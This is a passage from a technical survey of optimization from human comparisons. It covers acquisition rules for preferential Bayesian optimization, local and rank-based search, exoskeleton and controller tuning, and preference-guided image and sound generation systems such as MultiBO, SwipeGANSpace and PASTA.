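$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a\succ b] = \mu(x) + \frac{\varphi(\tau)}{\Phi(\tau)}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[f(x),\,f(a)-f(b)]}{\sqrt{v+1}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{v+1}}$$

where φ is the Gaussian density. The factor φ/Φ is large when the answer is a surprise, so it does the same job as the factor 1 − P̂ in the two-weight reward model.

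### Rules for choosing the next pair

Early versions used Thompson sampling, in which the labeler compares the highest points of two functions drawn from the posterior. According to Menn and colleagues, newer rules have outperformed it.

The most common rule today is the *expected utility of the best option*. It picks the pair (a, b) with the highest E[max(f(a), f(b))], which favors settings that both look good but might turn out to differ. The *knowledge gradient* instead asks how good the learner's recommendation will be after the answer:

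$$P(a\succ b)\,\max_x \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid a\succ b] \;+\; P(b\succ a)\,\max_x \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid b\succ a]$$

In the example, the expected best of A and B is 0.56, but the knowledge gradient is only 0.46 because the labeler may pick the worse one. If answers were free of error, both would be 0.56. Lin and colleagues proved in 2022 that, without noise, a pair with the highest expected best also has the highest knowledge gradient. Researchers used the expected best in place of the knowledge gradient because they thought the knowledge gradient was intractable. Wu and Gardner's formula makes it tractable by giving the expected scores after either answer directly. The formula is exact only for the next answer, because the Gaussian process it starts from is still an approximation.

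They tested the exact rule on six standard functions with two to seven dimensions. A program answered four initial comparisons per dimension and then 100 more, and each result was an average of 20 runs. When comparisons among the best 1% of settings were wrong 10% of the time, the knowledge gradient beat random pairs, the expected best and a rule called log expected improvement on five of the six functions. It also beat nearly all the other methods when the error rate was 30%. Log expected improvement was designed for numeric scores, yet it performed about as well as the expected best, so a good general-purpose rule may lose little when used with comparisons.

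The two main rules behave differently late in a search. On a two-dimensional test function, the expected-best rule chose pairs of settings that almost coincided at the estimated peak. The knowledge-gradient rule kept its two settings on either side of the peak, because it predicted that comparing nearly identical settings would give an almost random answer. The answers in that test contained no errors, so this separation was unnecessary, and the expected-best rule finished slightly closer to the maximum, with a gap of 0.0182 against 0.0191. The noise level that the learner assumes therefore matters as well as the rule.

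Theory gives limited help in choosing. Astudillo and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under regularity conditions, the average final shortfall with the expected best shrinks faster than one over the number of queries. *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave the first bound on total regret, for an optimistic algorithm that compares each new setting with the previous one. Menn and colleagues point out that this algorithm needs numeric scores to tune its model, which a person who can only compare settings doesn't provide.

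### Comparisons that don't connect

The expected-best rule almost always picks two settings that nobody has tried before. *Adaptive KappaSharp* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leaves the comparisons disconnected from one another. If the labeler prefers A to B and C to D, the scores of A and B could both rise by 5 without contradicting either answer. Ten such comparisons cover 20 settings and give information about the difference within each pair, but how the pairs compare with one another depends entirely on the kernel. A better approximation of the posterior can't fix this, because the answers don't contain the missing information.

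Shao and colleagues tried connecting the comparisons by reusing the previous setting in each one. They tested this on 11 simulated problems with 5 to 20 dimensions, with 60 runs of 50 queries per problem. The results were significantly worse than the standard method's on seven problems and better on none. Apparently a second new setting in each comparison is more useful than the connection.

Their alternative adjusts the fitting step and leaves the choice of pairs unchanged. It pulls the estimated scores toward zero, more strongly where the prior is weak. It leaves this correction out of the precision used to estimate uncertainty, because including it would make the learner overconfident and discourage exploration. Applied in every round, the correction helped on five problems and hurt on two. An adaptive version applies it only when the model has been confident about recent comparisons.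 This version helped on five problems and didn't significantly hurt any. On one of those five, a simulated controller for plasma medicine with 16 parameters, the result improved by 10.9%. The researchers didn't adjust their significance tests for the number of problems, so a narrow win on any single problem is weak evidence.

### Many dials

In high dimensions, a global search uses most of its comparisons in unexplored corners of the space. Menn and colleagues adapted three kinds of local search to comparisons. The most robust keeps a *trust region*, a box around the best setting so far, and chooses new settings only inside it. The box doubles in size after several new settings in a row beat the current best, and halves after several in a row lose to it.

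The other two estimate a slope by comparing about d nearby settings and fitting a Gaussian process, whose derivatives are also Gaussian. One then steps uphill, while the other also uses the estimated curvature to choose the direction and length of its step, as Newton's method does. Using curvature helped on most standard test functions, although, as Menn and colleagues acknowledge, curvature from an approximate model of yes-or-no answers could easily be worthless.

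They also tuned linear walking policies for two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper with 33 parameters and a two-legged walker with 102. Each run started from the best of 5d random policies and then tried 10d more, which means about 330 comparisons for the hopper and 1,020 for the walker. The totals add up the returns of all the policies tried:

| Method | Hopper, best return | Hopper, total | Walker, best return | Walker, total |
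|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust region | 768 | 91,796 | 275 | 37,517 |
| Slope, from random nearby settings | 453 | 82,143 | 267 | 40,389 |
| Slope and curvature | 427 | 81,884 | 202 | 31,895 |
| Expected best, whole space | 629 | 7,324 | 122 | −6,975 |
| Random search | 360 | 4,888 | 113 | −6,580 |

The trust region's lead in best return on the hopper is small compared with the standard deviation over ten runs, which is about 300. The difference in totals is much larger because the local methods mostly tried decent policies, while the global one kept trying terrible ones. That would matter a lot if the robot could break or had to carry a person.

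These results depend on the good start. When the search began from two random policies, the slope-based methods did worse than random search. Local search also helped less on very smooth functions, where a few distant comparisons reveal the overall shape. Computing time is another constraint. On the walker, the trust-region method took about 17 seconds per new policy and the global method 22, while the fastest slope-based method took a fraction of a second.

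### Search without a model of the score

Some methods search without fitting a model. *Dueling bandit gradient descent*, which Yue and Joachims introduced in 2009 for tuning search engines, compares the current setting with one a short distance away in a random direction. If the new setting wins, the search moves part of the way toward it. Otherwise it stays where it is. For a concave score and a smooth link function, total regret after T comparisons in d dimensions grows at most in proportion to √d·T^(3/4), so halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many comparisons. The method needs only one answer per step, while Zhang and Ying's zeroth-order method needs a panel of evaluators.

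*Evolution strategies* use rankings of larger groups. The best-known, CMA-ES, draws a batch of settings from a Gaussian distribution, ranks them, and moves the center of the distribution toward the best ones. It also stretches the distribution along directions that have worked well. CMA-ES uses only the ranks, so replacing the score with any increasing function of the score doesn't affect the search. But the method must maintain a d × d matrix, which takes too long to update when d is 10,000, and it has few guarantees.

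Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, turned a ranking into a gradient estimate with a guarantee. Their method, ZO-RankSGD, draws m random Gaussian directions ξ₁, …, ξ_m and shows the labeler the outcomes at x + μξ₁, …, x + μξ_m, where μ sets how different they are. The labeler ranks the best k. Every pair whose order follows from the ranking contributes one difference, and the estimate is their average:

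$$g = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i\ \text{beats}\ j} (\xi_i - \xi_j), \qquad |E| = km - \frac{k(k+1)}{2}$$

The search then moves from x to x + ηg, where η is the step size. (The original minimizes a cost, so its signs are reversed.) If the labeler fully ranks six images, there are 15 pairs, and the directions get weights of 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5, divided by 15. If the labeler picks only the best, there are five pairs, and g is the winner's direction minus the average of the others.

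The number of pairs isn't a good measure of the information in a ranking. Picking the best of 100 settings gives 99 pairs and fully ranking ten gives only 45, but the full ranking worked better in Tang and colleagues' tests. All 99 pairs share the same winner, so if its direction is unrepresentative, the whole estimate is too. This part of the estimate's variance shrinks as k grows, but increasing m alone can't eliminate it.

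If the score is smooth and the rankings have no errors, the smallest slope among the points visited in T rounds is, on average, at most a constant times √(d/T), so quadrupling the rounds halves the bound. As with Zhang and Ying's bound, a small slope needn't mean a high score. The guarantee also requires μ to shrink as T grows, and people eventually can't tell the outcomes apart. Tang and colleagues advise using the smallest μ at which people still can.

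With simulated rankings, ZO-RankSGD beat CMA-ES on two functions of 100 variables and on three robot control tasks with 18 to 108 parameters. It also did about as well as a similar method that received numeric scores. Adding moderate noise to the scores before ranking them did little harm, though no theorem covers that case.

Tang and colleagues then applied the method to Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a text prompt and an array of random noise into an image. With a deterministic sampler, the same noise always gives the same image, and slightly different noise usually gives a similar one, so a search can adjust the noise without changing the model. They report an array of 576 numbers, although the model usually uses 4 × 64 × 64, or 16,384, for a 512-pixel image. The search began with the best of several random images. In each round, the user saw six images. They either ranked as many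 of the top ones as they liked or picked the best one to set the step size.

After 10 to 20 rounds, the example images have more accurate fingers and eyes, and one includes a glass of orange juice that the prompt asked for and the first image lacked. Images optimized for 50 rounds with CLIP, a program that scores how well an image matches a text, were sometimes worse than the originals. But the researchers did the ranking themselves and chose which examples to show. A user also sees 60 to 120 images in 10 to 20 rounds, and the researchers didn't test whether picking the best of 120 random images would have worked as well.

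### Exoskeletons

The clearest tests with people involve exoskeletons, motorized leg braces that walk for the wearer. A comfortable gait is hard to define numerically, but a wearer can usually tell whether one gait felt better than the last. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that fits a Gaussian process to the wearer's answers and chooses the next gait by Thompson sampling. The wearer compares each new gait with the previous one, so each comparison requires only one more stretch of walking. The wearer can also suggest a change, such as a longer step.

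Three able-bodied people tuned their step length in this way. After 20 trials, each ranked three gaits without knowing which one the algorithm favored. Tucker and colleagues report that the method consistently found gaits the wearers preferred. They also tried it on two gait features at once.

A grid of possible gaits grows too large to manage as features are added, so a second study that year searched along one line at a time, each passing through the best gait found so far. Six able-bodied people used it to tune six features, including the length, width and duration of their steps. Groups this small can show that people can answer the questions and that the search works on real hardware, but not how often it would find a wearer's favorite gait. People who need an exoskeleton to walk may also judge comfort differently.

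### Controllers

An engineer designing a controller often has a formula that captures part of what the user wants, and it is worth using. Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, combined numerical values from such a formula with human preferences to personalize an automated car. They tuned five weights that determine how strongly the car avoids hard acceleration, hard braking, fast cornering and jerky motion.

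The numeric measure was how closely a simulated drive resembled those of a group of human drivers. The learner used 100 simulated drives to fit a Gaussian process to this measure. It then modeled the passenger's score as the measure plus a correction, and used comparisons to fit a second Gaussian process to the correction. If the measure is already close to what the passenger wants, the correction is small and takes few comparisons to learn.

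In five trials, the combined model was as good before the first comparison as a preference-only search was after 10 to 15 comparisons, or 20 to 30 drives. It also proposed fewer unpleasant drives. A second way of combining the data, which estimated how strongly the two scores were correlated, was less consistent. But the passenger was a program that preferred drives resembling those of one particular driver, so the numeric measure and the simulated preferences had the same form. The combined model would save fewer comparisons for a passenger who cared about something the measure leaves out.

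Comparisons can also determine a controller's objective. In *model predictive control*, the controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead, picks the plan with the lowest cost and carries out its first step. The user cares about the resulting motion, but it is hard to foresee how the cost function will affect it. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) fits the cost function to comparisons of whole trajectories, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the cost as a negative score. It compares only trajectories that begin in the same state, since one that starts at the goal would otherwise always be preferred.

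The test system was three masses connected by springs, and a program marked whichever trajectory settled sooner as preferred. Starting from 20 random comparisons, the learner chose 20 more whose outcomes were hard to predict and that were unlike the earlier ones. The resulting controller brought the system to rest in 8.5 steps on average, compared with 8.9 for one trained on all 300 available comparisons. It did better from 101 of 200 starting states, so the two were about equally good.

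The full labeling effort was more than 40 answers. In every round, the program fitted the cost function twice and kept the version whose worst settling time was shorter. El Hasnaouy and colleagues note that in practice a person would have to make that choice too, which adds at least 20 comparisons of whole controllers over 20 rounds.

### Choosing a method

The number of parameters and the number of comparisons a person will answer considerably narrow the choice of method. The ranges below come mostly from simulations, and only the Gaussian process methods for a few parameters have been tested in the exoskeleton trials.

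| Dials | Answers | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 20, almost error-free | Golden-section search |
| 1 to 7 | 20 to 130 | Preferential Bayesian optimization, with the knowledge gradient if answers are noisy and the expected best if they aren't |
| 8 to 20 | 50 or more | The expected best, with the adaptive correction |
| 30 to 100 | Several hundred or more | A trust region around a good starting point |
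| 100 or more | Dozens of rankings or more | ZO-RankSGD, if people can rank several outcomes at once |

When comparisons are noisy, a Gaussian process has an advantage over line search even with one dial. It averages errors over neighboring settings, so the learner can make new comparisons instead of repeating old ones. If a rough numeric measure exists, fitting a model to it first is worthwhile for any number of dials. For many dials and no good starting point, Menn and colleagues suggest a global search followed by a local one, but they haven't yet tested this combination.

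## How do comparisons guide image and sound generation?

Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, imagine a woman who wants a picture of the street where she grew up. She rewrites her prompt until an image generator comes fairly close, but after that, rewording doesn't help. She can still tell which of several new images is closest to the street she remembers.

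Comparisons suit image and sound generation, but the space to search is much larger than that of a walking controller. StyleGAN, best known for generating realistic faces, turns a vector of 512 numbers into an image. Rajagopalan and colleagues report that their diffusion model uses about 16,000 numbers. They ask the user about 50 questions, which is as many as most people would put up with.

A user who chooses between two images 50 times provides at most 50 bits of information, but just deciding whether to raise or lower each of StyleGAN's 512 numbers would take 512 bits. Picking the best of four images instead provides up to 2 bits per answer, or 100 bits in 50 answers. Errors lower these limits quickly. Someone who picks the right one of two images 75% of the time provides at most 0.19 bits per answer, or about 9 bits in 50 answers. A usable system therefore has to search far fewer than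 512 directions, and it helps to know beforehand what people tend to want.

### Fewer directions

Many of the 512 directions hardly matter. *SwipeGANSpace* (Nakashima, Yang and Baba, 2024) chooses which directions to search using *principal component analysis*, which finds those along which a set of points varies most. The method computes the principal components of many sampled StyleGAN vectors and searches only the top 4, 8 or 16. Fifty bits then amount to about 12 per component with four components, or 3 with sixteen. The drawback is that many faces can no longer be reached, however many answers someone gives. Random faces from the four-component space looked much alike, while those from the larger spaces varied widely.

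*Interactive Optimization of Generative Image Modeling using Sequential Subspace Search and Content-based Guidance* (Chong, Shen and colleagues, 2019) keeps all 512 dimensions but has the user explore only a small part of the space in each round. The user sees four images and moves a slider for each to set its weight in an average of the four latent vectors. The weights add up to one, so the user is exploring three directions. The program records that the user's favorite blend beat the original four images, updates a Gaussian process, and picks three new images to mix with the blend. To avoid picking three similar images, it treats each new one as having scored as well as the best so far before choosing the next.

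Three people took an average of 53 seconds per round with four sliders and 17 seconds with one, so the time per slider was about the same. In simulations on 512-dimensional test functions, four sliders got closer to the optimum than one in 20 rounds. But at the speeds measured, 20 rounds would take a person about 18 minutes with four sliders and 6 with one, so the simulations don't show which is better for the same effort.

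Chong and colleagues also asked eight people to recreate faces from photographs, using their slider system and iGAN, in which the user draws the desired image. Fifty crowdworkers then compared the results and preferred those from the slider system 77% of the time. However, the slider system also had tools for painting and erasing, and its users started from a random face instead of a blank canvas. The result supports adding sliders to a drawing program, but the study didn't isolate the effect of comparisons.

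Another way to reduce the space is to search only attributes that people can name. Few people could rate the anger in a face from 0 to 100, but most could say which of two faces looks angrier. Helbling, Rozell and colleagues (2023), in *PrefGen*, assume that the user has a target t in a space of such attributes and prefers whichever image is closer to it:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k\left(\lVert t-b\rVert^2-\lVert t-a\rVert^2\right)}}$$

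Here a and b are the two images' attributes, and k measures how consistent the user is. Each answer indicates which side of the midpoint the target is on, so the search resembles binary search. The best version places each pair symmetrically around the current estimate, along the direction of greatest uncertainty.

The distance between the two images matters too. Suppose the user wants a face aged 45 and the current estimate is 40. Comparing 20 with 60 and comparing 39 with 41 both test whether the target is above 40. But the difference in squared distances from the target is 400 for the first pair and only 20 for the second, so the first question is much easier to answer. Helbling and colleagues acknowledge that their placement rule doesn't account for this kind of noise in users' answers.

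The researchers tested the method on two attributes, age and head direction, with a simulated user who never made mistakes. After 30 questions, only 0.003% of random attribute settings were closer to the target than the estimate was, compared with 5.7% when the questions were random. Performance declined gradually when the researchers added noise. Because no people took part, it is unclear how well the method would work for attributes like anger, which it was designed for.

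### One round of SwipeGANSpace

SwipeGANSpace borrows its interface from dating apps. It shows one face at a time, and the user swipes right if the new face is better than the previous one and left if it is worse. Each round has five steps:

1. A bandit algorithm chooses one principal component to vary. It scores each component by the share of its past changes that the user liked, plus an upper-confidence bonus for components it has rarely varied.
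2. A Gaussian process fitted to the answers about that component proposes a new value for it.
3. The program sets every other component to its best value so far.
4. StyleGAN turns the result into a face, and the user swipes.
5. The component earns a reward of 1 if the user preferred the new face and 0 otherwise, and the program updates its estimates.

The bonus after t rounds is √(0.5 ln t / N), where N is the number of times the program has varied the component. Suppose one component mostly affects age. After 20 rounds, the program has varied it 8 times and the user liked 5 of the changes, so its score is 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06. Another component adds glasses, and the user liked 1 of its 2 changes. Its score is 0.50 + 0.87 = 1.37, so the program tries glasses next.

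This design keeps each search one-dimensional, but it has two weaknesses. The reward depends on the previous face, so after an ugly face almost any change wins, and the component that changed gets undeserved credit. Choosing each component's value separately also ignores interactions between components. For example, a beard that suits an older face may look wrong on a younger one.

Nakashima and colleagues first tested the system on ten target faces. A face-recognition program answered each question by measuring which image was more similar to the target. The baseline fitted a single Gaussian process to all the components at once. The two methods did about equally well with four components, but the bandit version approached the target faster with eight, and its advantage was larger with sixteen. The targets came from the search space, so they were always reachable.

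In the user study, 14 people aged 18 to 27, 13 of them men, created avatars for six occupations, such as lawyer and teacher. Each occupation used a different combination of method (bandit, baseline or random faces) and number of components (4 or 16). Participants worked on computers, without swiping, and could make up to 50 comparisons per avatar. They rated the bandit version as more efficient than the others. Its median rating on a seven-point scale was 2 points higher with 4 components and 1 point higher with 16.

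This is the opposite of the pattern in the simulations, where the bandit made no difference with four components. Participants' comments suggest that the results differed because the baseline often showed them almost the same face twice. People find this frustrating, but a program can still measure tiny differences in similarity. The ratings are weak evidence, though, because each person tried each combination only once and some occupations seemed easier than others.

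The bandit version had the same problem to a lesser degree. Participants complained about near-identical pairs and took longer to choose with either search method than with random faces. One wanted to change only the glasses, but other features kept changing. Others wanted to reject both faces, or to keep the winner on screen for the next comparison. Keeping the winner would also partly fix the problem of undeserved credit, because a new face would then have to beat a good one.

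Some participants changed their minds during the search. One preferred male avatars, but seeing several female ones shifted that preference for a while. Another found a completely unexpected face inspiring. A model that assumes one fixed score treats such changes as errors. Nakashima and colleagues suggest giving older rewards less weight, which would help the system follow the user's changing taste but also discard some of the few answers it has.

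### Picking several images at once

MultiBO, a system by Rajagopalan and colleagues, shows four images each round and lets the user pick one or more, to try to learn more from each round. It also searches over the settings of a warp instead of thousands of latent numbers. The warp is applied inside a diffusion model, where *self-attention* layers let each region of the image draw on information from the others, using features laid out in a grid. MultiBO shifts, stretches, rotates and bends this grid, with nine control points determining the bending. It does so only during the first fifth of the denoising steps, when changes affect the result most.

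In each round, MultiBO finds the setting with the highest expected improvement over the best one so far. It places four candidates between these two settings, then moves each one at random, mostly in the directions where the predicted score changes fastest. This makes the four resulting images less likely to look the same, even when the two settings are close together.

If the user picks a single image w, the model is a four-way version of Bradley–Terry:

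$$P(w) = \frac{e^{f_w}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{f_j}}$$

where f_j is the hidden score of image j. If the user may pick any set S of images, the probability becomes

$$P(S) = \frac{e^{\sum_{j\in S} f_j}}{\prod_{j=1}^{4}\left(1+e^{f_j}\right)-1}$$

This treats the user as accepting or rejecting each image independently, with acceptance odds of e^(f_j). The −1 excludes the case where the user accepts nothing. There are 15 possible answers, so one round provides up to 3.9 bits of information.

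The second formula also gives the score a zero point, which ordinary comparisons can't do. An image scores zero if the user would accept it half the time when free to reject every image. If the user picks one image and leaves three, that is therefore evidence that the three are poor, not just worse than the one they picked.

The second formula does not reduce to the first when the user picks one image, although Rajagopalan and colleagues state that it does. If all four scores are zero, the first formula gives each image a probability of 1/4, while the second gives each single pick 1/15 because it also allows for larger sets. A program should therefore use the first formula only if users are told to pick exactly one image.

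### Results against five baselines

In the experiments, a person tried to get from a starting image to a visible target image in 50 rounds. The five baselines were two generators retrained on preferences, Diffusion-DPO and IterComp, and three methods that steer an existing generator while it produces an image, DNO, DAS and DEMON. Thirty volunteers then looked at the finished images and picked the two methods that came closest to the target. The mean rank counts any method outside an evaluator's top two as third:

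| Method | What guided it | Win rate | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBO | A person's picks | 71% | 1.31 |
| MultiBO | Automatic measure of distance to the target | 32% | 2.36 |
| DEMON | A person's picks | 16% | 2.67 |
| MultiBO | Automatic score for beauty | 11% | 2.73 |
| DEMON | Automatic score for beauty | 10% | 2.79 |
| IterComp | Earlier training on preferences | 6% | 2.81 |
| DNO | Automatic score for general appeal | 5% | 2.87 |
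| DAS | Automatic score for general appeal | 1% | 2.98 |

Most of these comparisons are uneven, because only the methods in the first three rows had information about the target. The most informative one is between MultiBO and DEMON, both guided by a person. DEMON stopped improving after about 30 rounds, while MultiBO kept getting closer to the target. The evaluators agreed fairly well, and the gap between the two methods is large.

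The person-guided version of MultiBO produced images with an average distance of 0.55 from the target on LPIPS, an automatic measure of how different two images look. The version that used LPIPS to choose images averaged 0.59. Rajagopalan and colleagues conclude that people notice things that such measures don't capture. That would explain why evaluators preferred the person-guided images, but not why those images also did better on LPIPS. With three runs per target, the difference may be partly due to chance.

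Showing more images per round helped up to a point. After 50 rounds, the distance fell from 0.68 with two images per round to 0.55 with four and 0.54 with six, but rose to 0.64 with ten. The researchers attribute the poor result for ten to people choosing less reliably when they have too much to look at. Showing four images per round also meant the user saw twice as many images in total as with two, which may explain some of the improvement.

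MultiBO sometimes failed to reach the target. The search could stall when all four images were about equally good or bad, and warping the attention features can't produce every change a user might want. Users also have to wait for new images between rounds. Because users could see the target, the experiments didn't test the childhood street example, where the user has only a memory to compare with.

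### Planning the questions in advance

A search like MultiBO's must be repeated for each new picture. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, instead try to learn a person's preferences in a form that carries over to other pictures. They assume a person's score for a picture is a weighted sum of features from the image-and-text model CLIP, and choose questions that should reveal the weights quickly.

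Four policies each build a prompt by adding one phrase at a time, up to six. After every phrase, the user sees the four images that the partial prompts produce and picks the best. The user's taste is unknown at the start, so the method assumes that each image is equally likely to be picked. The information from each comparison then depends only on the covariance of the four images' features, which is large when the images differ. The method chooses the policies to maximize the total information, with more weight on features that matter for the kinds of images it will later produce.

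Schacht and colleagues search over how often each policy uses each phrase in each position, because a vocabulary of 1,000 phrases allows 10¹⁸ six-phrase prompts, too many to search. Their approach needs only 6,000 numbers per policy. They prove that the objective is concave in these numbers, so a standard algorithm can find the best design. As with D-optimal designs, the basic version of their method can plan every question in advance but can't rule out questions with obvious answers.

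A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, simulated users who preferred one of ten styles, such as noir or watercolor. After training on 10 to 50 sets of prompts, the learned weights predicted about 60% of its choices among four new images, compared with 25% for guessing. Predictions were less accurate when the questions were random, especially with little data. But even ten sets of prompts contain 60 questions, which is more than the usual limit. The language model also received a written description of each style, and a person who can describe a style can put that description in the prompt. The experiment shows that the design reduces the number of questions needed, but not that it works for tastes people can't put into words.

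### Learning what to offer next

With only a few answers from a user, a system has to rely on what it has already learned about people. *Preference Adaptive and Sequential Text-to-Image Generation* (Nabati, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2025) introduces PASTA, which uses just five rounds of choices. The user types a short prompt, and PASTA produces four longer versions of it and shows four images for each. The user picks the best set, and PASTA writes four new prompts based on the choices so far. Five four-way choices carry at most 10 bits of information, which is far too little to search a latent space but enough to distinguish between a few kinds of user.

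Unlike the searches described above, PASTA has a learned policy. The state is the history of prompts, images and choices, the action is the set of four prompts to try next, and the reward is the user's satisfaction at the end. An early set of prompts can be worthwhile even if the user likes none of the images. For "an image of happiness", offering a family, a landscape, a puppy and an abstract painting may please the user less than four puppies would, but it reveals more about what happiness means to them.

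To train this policy, Nabati and colleagues had about 100 paid raters complete over 7,000 five-turn sessions. They used these sessions and existing datasets of image preferences to build a model of users. They assumed a fixed number of user types, each with its own scoring function for images. A set of images is scored mostly on its best images, because raters were told to judge sets that way, and users are more likely to choose a set with a higher score. Training alternates between estimating which type best explains each person's answers and adjusting each type's scoring function to fit the people assigned to it.

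Predictions improved as the number of types increased to about 16, at which point they were about 70% accurate on the raters' data. Some types had recognizable tastes, such as for pictures of animals or food. The researchers used this model to simulate another 30,000 sessions.

In each turn, a language model writes 25 candidate prompts, and for each one a second network estimates how satisfied the user will eventually be if PASTA offers it. There are 12,650 possible sets of four prompts. PASTA avoids comparing them by assuming that a set's value is the average value of its prompts, so it only has to rank the candidates. To keep the set varied, it takes at most one prompt from each of five categories.

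The second network learns from recorded sessions through *implicit Q-learning*, which estimates how well a session can go from a given point by giving more weight to the recorded choices that turned out well. The method doesn't need to estimate the value of choices missing from the data. However, the rewards came from the user model rather than the raters' own satisfaction scores, so any errors in that model carry over to the policy.

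New raters judged whether each turn's images were better than those of the turn before. A version of PASTA trained only on simulated sessions, in which a model fitted to real people made the choices, did slightly worse than the same language model without this training. Training on real sessions helped, and combining both kinds of data worked best, so the simulated sessions were useful only as a supplement to real ones.

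Raters also compared the final images directly, and Nabati and colleagues report an 85% relative improvement over the untrained model. They don't give the underlying percentages, but if there were no ties, a split of about 65% to 35% would produce that figure. With a different image generator and no retraining, the improvement was 20%. In the turn-by-turn evaluation, the researchers tested the versions at different times instead of assigning raters at random, so differences between groups of raters may explain part of those results.

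### Exploring sounds with an agent

Sound synthesizers have dozens of technical settings whose effects are hard to predict. Scurto, Van Kerrebroeck and colleagues (2019), in *Designing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human Parameter Exploration*, built Co-Explorer, a reinforcement-learning agent that adjusts these settings while a sound designer listens. The sound-design version has ten settings with 100 levels each, and each action moves one setting up or down by one level.

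Co-Explorer users give positive or negative feedback instead of comparisons. They can use *guiding feedback* to judge the agent's recent actions, or *zone feedback* to label the current region of the space as interesting or not. Guiding feedback is close to a comparison in practice, since "keep going that way" implies that the sound is getting better. Listeners need a moment to react, so the program credits their feedback to actions from the last few seconds.

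A neural network learns to predict the feedback for each action in each state, and the agent favors the action with the highest prediction. The agent ignores later rewards because Scurto and colleagues didn't want to assume that a user's wishes stay the same throughout a session. It also seeks settings unlike those it has visited. The user can send it back to an earlier sound or to an unexplored region, or turn the knobs by hand.

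Twelve professionals, including composers and sound designers, tried Co-Explorer in a workshop. In the first task, they had 25 minutes to explore a set of sounds and then picked five representative ones. On average, they let the agent run by itself for 13 minutes. They gave guiding feedback between 54 and 1,489 times each, so the limit of 50 questions doesn't apply when an answer takes one keystroke and the sound keeps playing. All twelve found jumping to an unexplored region useful for finding different sounds. Opinions on the learning were more mixed, and three people wanted the agent to react faster to feedback. The workshop didn't test a version without learning, so it can't show how much the feedback improved the agent's suggestions.

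### One person's taste or everyone's

All the image systems above can work with an existing generator without retraining it. Wallace and colleagues instead retrained a generator on many people's comparisons using Diffusion-DPO, an adaptation of direct preference optimization. The original method needs the probability of each output, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model because it produces an image by removing noise over many steps. Diffusion-DPO instead uses how accurately the model removes noise, and trains it to do this better for preferred images than for rejected ones, relative to the model it started from.

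Rajagopalan and colleagues describe several successors. IterComp repeatedly retrains its reward models along with the generator, and CaPO uses no human labels. DDIM-InPO, SmPO-Diffusion and Inversion-DPO change the loss, for example by working backward from a finished image to the noise that could have produced it. An older group of methods, including DDPO and DPOK, treats each denoising step as an action and uses reinforcement learning to maximize a fitted reward.

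Retraining takes far more comparisons than a personal search. Rajagopalan and colleagues report that Diffusion-DPO took more than 58,000 image pairs. These comparisons are collected only once, and later users get better images without making any themselves. However, everyone gets the same model, so people who like dark, grainy pictures may be worse off if most labelers preferred bright, sharp ones.

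In the MultiBO experiments, MultiBO's images were more similar to the target than Diffusion-DPO's (0.94 against 0.84 on a CLIP-based measure), as expected, since Diffusion-DPO had no information about the target. Both methods averaged 0.264 on HPSv2, an automatic score based on many people's preferences. By that measure, searching for one person's target didn't make the images less appealing in general. IterComp scored higher than both on HPSv2, at 0.271.

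However, automatic scores are a poor substitute for a person's choices. When DNO and DAS maximized a score for beauty, they reached about 7.7, compared with 6.7 for MultiBO with a person choosing, but their images were bad in ways that a user looking at each one would notice at once. The reaching robot's spinning was the same kind of failure.

The two approaches can also be combined. A search could start from a retrained generator, and Rajagopalan and colleagues plan to use existing reward models as a starting guess for the user's score. PASTA already combines the approaches to some extent, since it learns from many people which questions to ask and then adapts to the individual user.

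### Satisfaction without an efficient search

People can be happy with an image even if the search did little to find it, so their final rating is a poor measure of the search. Among 50 random faces, one may well be good enough. In the SwipeGANSpace study, some participants who saw only random faces still got an avatar close to the one they had described beforehand, and others were satisfied with a face unlike the one they had planned.

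Like ZO-RankSGD, MultiBO was not tested against picking the best of the same number of random images, which would be 200 for a full search. The difference between MultiBO and DEMON suggests that the search method matters, but they also searched different spaces.

Scurto and colleagues' pilot study shows that users can struggle to tell whether a system is learning. Four sound designers each tried three early agents. One always took the action that past feedback favored, one ignored the feedback and moved at random, and one did each half the time. Only one participant noticed that the random agent was random, and nobody strongly preferred any of the three.
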